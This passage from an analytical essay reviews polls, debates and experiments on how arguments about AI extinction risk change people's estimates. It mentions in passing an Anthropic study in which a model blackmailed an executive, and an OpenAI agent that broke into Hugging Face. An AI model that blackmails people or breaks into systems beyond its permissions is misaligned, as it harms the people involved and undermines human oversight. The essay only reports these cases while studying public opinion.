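| If an evaluator finds such an AI | 28% | 0.4% | 27.6 |
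| If none does by 2030 | 8% | 0.05% | 8.0 |

Each group's estimate today is the average of its two possible later estimates, weighted by how likely the group thinks each result is. For the concerned group, that is 0.6 × 28 + 0.4 × 8, or 20 percent. The alarming result would more than triple the skeptics' estimate but still widen the gap, because the concerned group's estimate would rise by far more percentage points. Only the reassuring result would bring the groups closer. The expected gap is 19.7 points, almost the same as today, if the true chance of the alarming result is 60 percent, and 11.9 points if it is 20 percent. Resolving a crux therefore closes much of the gap only if the two sides expect different results and the skeptics' expectation is closer to the truth.

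The forecasters agreed more about the distant future. The skeptics gave a median probability of 30 percent that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40 percent. Much of their dispute about this century was thus about speed, which was also a main disagreement between the *AI 2027* forecasters and Narayanan and Kapoor before their joint statement. An optimist who expects powerful AI to take centuries won't find even a good essay about misaligned goals very relevant.

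Some of the 2022 forecasts can now be checked, and they show that both groups underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6 percent. AI systems did so in July 2025. The experts were less wrong about AI, but across all the subjects in the tournament the two groups' short-term forecasts were about equally accurate. The Institute also found no clear link between how accurate people had been and how likely they thought extinction was. These results therefore give neither group much reason to defer to the other about this century's larger risks.

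## What happens when members of the public meet these arguments?

The Forecasting Research Institute's participants spent weeks on the arguments, but most people meet them in a headline, a video or a talk, and may not think about them again. Researchers have tested the effect of such brief exposure, usually by asking people how likely an AI catastrophe is before and after showing them such material.

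### Arguments with objections attached

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four small polls of Americans in 2024, with about 570 participants in all and 500 in the largest. Participants first estimated how likely very advanced AI would be to cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave a new estimate. The average estimate was 24 percent and the median 11 percent.

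In the first poll, each argument came with a short list of counterarguments. One argument was that humans dominate other animals by thinking and coordinating better, so an AI that did both better than humans would dominate humans. AI Impacts listed the objection that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but do not seem to have dominated them. Of the 40 people who saw counterarguments, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept theirs the same. Many of those who lowered their estimates also said they found the argument fairly compelling.

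The pollsters then removed the counterarguments. In the largest poll, 20 percent of people raised their estimates, 15 percent lowered them, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points, a very small effect. If people who changed their estimates had been equally likely to raise or lower them, chance would produce a gap this large between the two groups about 7 percent of the time.

The pollsters concluded that the counterarguments had caused the fall in the first poll. This is plausible, but they compared separate polls instead of randomly deciding who saw counterarguments, so other differences between the polls may have contributed. People who entered their answers with a slider changed their estimates much more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice.

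One reader on LessWrong called the counterarguments "consistently bad" and suggested stronger ones. If weak objections were enough to lower participants' estimates, the participants may have been reacting mainly to the fact that objections existed.

One of the eleven arguments was a control. The pollsters introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. It ranked third for being compelling and third from last for raising estimates. These rankings are unreliable, because only about 45 people would have read each argument if the pollsters divided them evenly, but people may have called the music argument compelling because they believed it. One participant rated a different argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26 percent to zero. Researchers therefore can't assume that a text people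 find convincing has changed their minds. Field's survey of experts suggested the same.

The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising participants' estimates of the risk. The text cited experts who put the risk at up to about 5 percent, while the median participant had started at 11 percent. A commenter suggested that anyone who trusted the experts therefore had a reason to become less worried. The 5 percent figure that Bengio cites as a warning could reassure many members of the public.

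The arguments that raised estimates most were about people using AI to impose their own idea of a good future, AI helping to develop other dangerous technologies, and change coming too fast for people to control. Arguments about AI systems with bad goals were less persuasive. The four-step case that most safety writers defend may therefore not be the most persuasive to the public, although these rankings are also unreliable.

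### Does answering the objection help?

Bengio's essay and the question-and-answer collections state an objection and then reply to it. In the AI Impacts polls, some participants read an argument alone and others read an argument with objections, but nobody read a reply to an objection. The polls suggest that listing objections without answering them may make readers less worried, but they don't show that replies backfire.

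One reader proposed adding a response to each counterargument. The reader thought this might just reverse the effect again, but hoped it would cancel the influence of merely seeing an objection and leave people better informed.

Experiments on other subjects give some support to that hope. On average, messages that raise and refute objections are more persuasive than messages that ignore them, while those that raise objections without refuting them are less persuasive. The differences are small and vary a lot between studies.

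Schmid and Betsch (2019), in *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions*, ran six experiments on how to respond to people who deny scientific findings, such as those about vaccines. When nobody answered the denier, the audience's attitudes toward vaccination and similar behavior got worse. Giving the facts and exposing the denier's rhetorical techniques each helped. But *Debunking*, a meta-analysis of 52 results from 6,878 people, found that although corrections had large effects, false beliefs often partly survived them, especially when people had thought of reasons to support the false claim.

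These studies are only a rough guide, because the researchers who ran them were correcting claims they knew to be false. Many optimist objections are predictions about AI that nobody can check yet, and some may be right. If a sound objection lowers a reader's estimate of the risk, the writer helped that reader by mentioning it.

The effect probably also depends on whether readers already hold the objection. Let *h* be the share who do, and suppose a reply raises their estimates by *a* points. The other readers meet the objection for the first time, and suppose it lowers their estimates by *r* points even after the reply. The average change is then

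*ha* − (1 − *h*)*r*.

If *a* is 3 and *r* is 1, the reply raises the average estimate only when more than a quarter of readers already hold the objection. If 10 percent do, the average falls by 0.6 points. A person who looks up a question on AISafety.info probably already has that doubt. Someone who reads all of Bengio's essay encounters objections from thirteen kinds of doubter, some of which they may never have considered. A collection that lets people choose their questions might therefore be safer than an essay, if people who read a reply do remain partly persuaded by the objection.

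A proper test would randomly assign people to read an argument alone, with an objection, or with an objection and a reply. It would need about 2,100 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 1.3 points, if people's changes had a standard deviation of 15 points, which is a guess.

### Objections raised in front of an audience

A talk by Nate Soares at Harvard on March 11, 2026, came closer to testing objections with replies. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Soares and the event's moderator, Greg Kestin, the event began with a 13-minute summary of the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin then spent about 35 minutes questioning Soares and raising counterarguments, including that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another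 13 minutes.

About 180 people attended, and 89 completed a survey before and after. Each of the 89 chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50 to 70 percent.

The median exaggerates the change, because it is the middle person's answer and jumps 20 points when that answer moves up by one range. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 stayed in the same range. The share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 percent.

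People who said they had known little about the subject changed their views the most. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it before.

| Familiarity before the talk | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
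| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups started with similar estimates, so having more room to rise does not explain why the newcomers moved more. An obvious explanation is that the arguments were new to them, but the survey asked about familiarity only after the talk. People who had just changed their minds might look back and decide they had known very little, which would produce some of the same pattern. The fall among experts is too small to mean much, since only two people moved.

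The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and half of them began with estimates far above those of most AI researchers. People who disliked the talk may have left without filling in the second survey. Others may have felt they should report more concern after listening to Soares for an hour, even though the survey was anonymous. There was no comparison group, such as people who heard Soares without the objections or attended a talk on something else. Nobody checked whether the changes lasted. The event suggests that people can become more worried after hearing objections and a speaker's answers to them, but it can't show how much the answers contributed.

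In June 2023 a public debate moved opinion the other way. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, while LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a swing of 3 percentage points toward LeCun and Mitchell, who therefore won.

The 3-point swing against Bengio and Tegmark doesn't show that their opponents argued better. About 67 percent of the audience had sided with Bengio and Tegmark at the start, so they had twice as many supporters to lose. If 9 percent of each side had switched, about 6 percent of the audience would have left Bengio and Tegmark's side and 3 percent would have joined it. That would have produced the same swing, even though each pair had persuaded an equal share of the people who initially disagreed with it.

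### Articles, videos and a packet of warnings

News reports probably reach more people than debates do. In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to reduce such risks, tested ten articles and videos on 500 Americans and Dutch people, 50 per item. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. Videos had a larger effect than articles.

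The study also asked people to rank events that could cause extinction, and counted an item as raising awareness if a person ranked AI higher afterward or mentioned it for the first time. By this measure, awareness rose in 40 percent of people on average, with a range of 26 to 64 percent across items. The measure is generous, because anyone who has just watched a video about AI will easily think of it. It also ignores people who ranked AI lower afterward. By a similar measure, AI Impacts could have reported that its arguments worked on 20 percent of people, without mentioning the 15 percent who became less worried.

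The average is better evidence, because random rises and falls tend to cancel out. But every participant saw something about the dangers of AI, so the study can't separate the effect of the items from people's wish to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted. It also did not measure how long the change lasted.

Asking people directly whether they have changed their minds produces even higher numbers. In a pilot study by Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, 79 percent of people reported being more concerned after about three minutes with educational material. That figure may be inflated, because most of them had little reason to give an answer that would disappoint the person asking.

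In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled experiment on whether people see AI differently when writers describe it in human terms, such as by saying it "thinks". They found little or no immediate effect. To check that a text could change opinions in one sitting, they gave another group a "Doomsday" packet of warnings. It contained excerpts from a paper on catastrophic risks, a newspaper report on Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic study in which a model blackmailed an executive.

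The final analysis included 97 Doomsday readers, none of whom had a background in computer science. After reading, they were less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. Hou and colleagues compared these readers' answers only with their own earlier ones, but they had assigned the packets at random, so the 718 people who read neutral texts can serve as a comparison group. The table shows each group's average change on five-point scales.

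| What people rated | Doomsday readers | Readers of neutral texts |
|---|---|---|
| How positive AI's effect on society is | −0.40 | +0.10 |
| How much safety testing can achieve | −0.32 | +0.18 |
| How far they agree that people may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.55 |

The first two effects are about half a point relative to the neutral texts. The apparent fall in worry about losing control in the last row is misleading because the questions changed. Before the reading, one question was whether AI can influence people's opinions, which is easy to accept. Afterward, one was whether people might become unable to turn AI off. Agreement fell in every group, but least among the Doomsday readers, so the warnings may well have made them more worried than they would otherwise have been. But the gap is only about 0.2 points if the comparison includes only people who read about language models.

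These effects are larger than the quarter-point effect that Hoes and Gilardi found for headlines about extinction, perhaps because the packet was seven or eight pages long. Both experiments show that warnings can change opinions for at least a few minutes, but neither tested whether a reply to an objection can.

### Do the replies address people's actual reasons?

A reply can help only if it addresses a reason that people have. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports such reasons from a survey by the think tank Rethink Priorities. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, had published a one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI in 2023. Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans what they thought of the statement and why, then sorted the reasons given by the 342 who disagreed, some of whom gave more than one.

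| Reason for disagreeing | Share | Typical remark |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | Climate change will harm us much sooner |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | Governments that use AI against their own people are a greater danger |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | Siri can't even take dictation reliably |
| People will control AI | 8.8% | AI does only what people program it to do |
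| AI has benefits | 8.8% | We should embrace it |
| AI is not capable of harm | 5.0% | It isn't conscious |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | Worried people watch too many movies |
| AI has no body | 0.6% | It couldn't do anything physical |

Safety writers have put much work into explaining why a machine might resist being switched off. Those explanations address people who think AI will stay under control and people who think it can't do harm, but the two groups together make up at most 14 percent of those who disagreed. The explanations may still matter to engineers and scientists, who raise these objections more often.

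The most common reason, that other problems matter more, is harder to answer. Three of the five collections respond to it, but mostly by comparing extinction with the harms AI already does, while many of the people in the survey were thinking of climate change, war or pandemics. The statement ranked AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and some people objected mainly to that. They might have supported rules for AI if they hadn't been asked to call it as serious as nuclear war. Younger people mentioned other priorities more often than older people (43.3 versus 27.8 percent).

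Bengio's point that laws and treaties take years to prepare is a good answer to people who say AI is not a threat yet. Rethink Priorities noticed that many people seemed to think AI's present weakness settled the matter, without saying why society could safely wait. Those people may need Bengio's point more than a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

None of the themes in the table concerns China or the concentration of power in a few companies, although both matter a great deal in the venture capitalists' case. The campaign groups' failure to answer those objections may therefore have done them little harm with the public in 2023, but it would matter more with a legislator.

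The survey asked people for their reasons, but people often don't know why they hold an opinion, and someone whose stated reason turns out to be wrong may find another. The sample did not represent the whole country. The answers are more than three years old, and AI's recent progress has probably made "not yet" a less common answer.

### Warnings, incidents and the polls of 2026

Focus groups from the summer of 2026 suggest that a real incident can persuade people whom warnings do not. For *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the research firm Engagious played scripts to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions on a dial as they listened. In late July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, to support its case for catastrophic risk. Liberals found this fairly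 convincing, but conservatives did not.

For the August groups, the firm replaced those warnings with the story of the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had a sizable effect and that people no longer dismissed the future dangers as scaremongering. This fits the AI Impacts result that expert opinion was the least effective argument. But the firm also changed other parts of the script, including an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, and the summary gives no figures for the effect.

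The firm also tested an optimistic script. Participants doubted its promises about health, food and economic growth, and did not believe AI would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children, one of the benefits Andreessen predicts. This is weak evidence against the optimists, because the test's main purpose was to develop a case for regulation, and an optimist might have written a better script.

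The July participants supported six specific policies, such as government testing and a kill switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners may therefore not need to win the argument about extinction to gain support for safety rules. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion. In its test of messages on 1,063 people, extinction was the weakest theme, while jobs and children were the strongest.

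By the autumn of 2026, worry about AI was widespread in the United States. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reports that 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, while 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

That 73 percent isn't directly comparable with the 59 percent who agreed with the extinction statement in a 2023 survey by Rethink Priorities, because being concerned about a danger is different from calling it a global priority. Results also varied between polls that used the same statement. A YouGov poll of US voters in July 2023 found 70 percent agreement, and that 11-point difference is almost as large as the apparent 14-point rise since then. Concern may well have grown, but these figures can't show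 by how much.

Essays are unlikely to have directly caused much of any increase in concern, because few people read them. Suppose 2 percent of adults read a long reply to the optimists and a third of those readers became concerned as a result, about the share who raised their estimates at the Harvard talk. That would add less than 1 percentage point to the national figure. Over the same period, people saw AI systems become far more capable, began using them at work, and heard about job losses, data centers, rogue agents and the resignation of Jacob Coxon. Any of these could have worried people who had never heard of Bengio or Yudkowsky.

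The essays could still have had an indirect influence. Journalists, politicians and employees of AI companies read them, and some of those employees later gave warnings that reached millions. Someone who already knows the argument that an AI might work around its restrictions may also take an incident like the one at Hugging Face more seriously. Polls that only count worried people can't detect this influence. Pollsters could ask the same people every few months what they had read and how worried they were, but people who choose to read about AI risk may already be growing more worried for other reasons.
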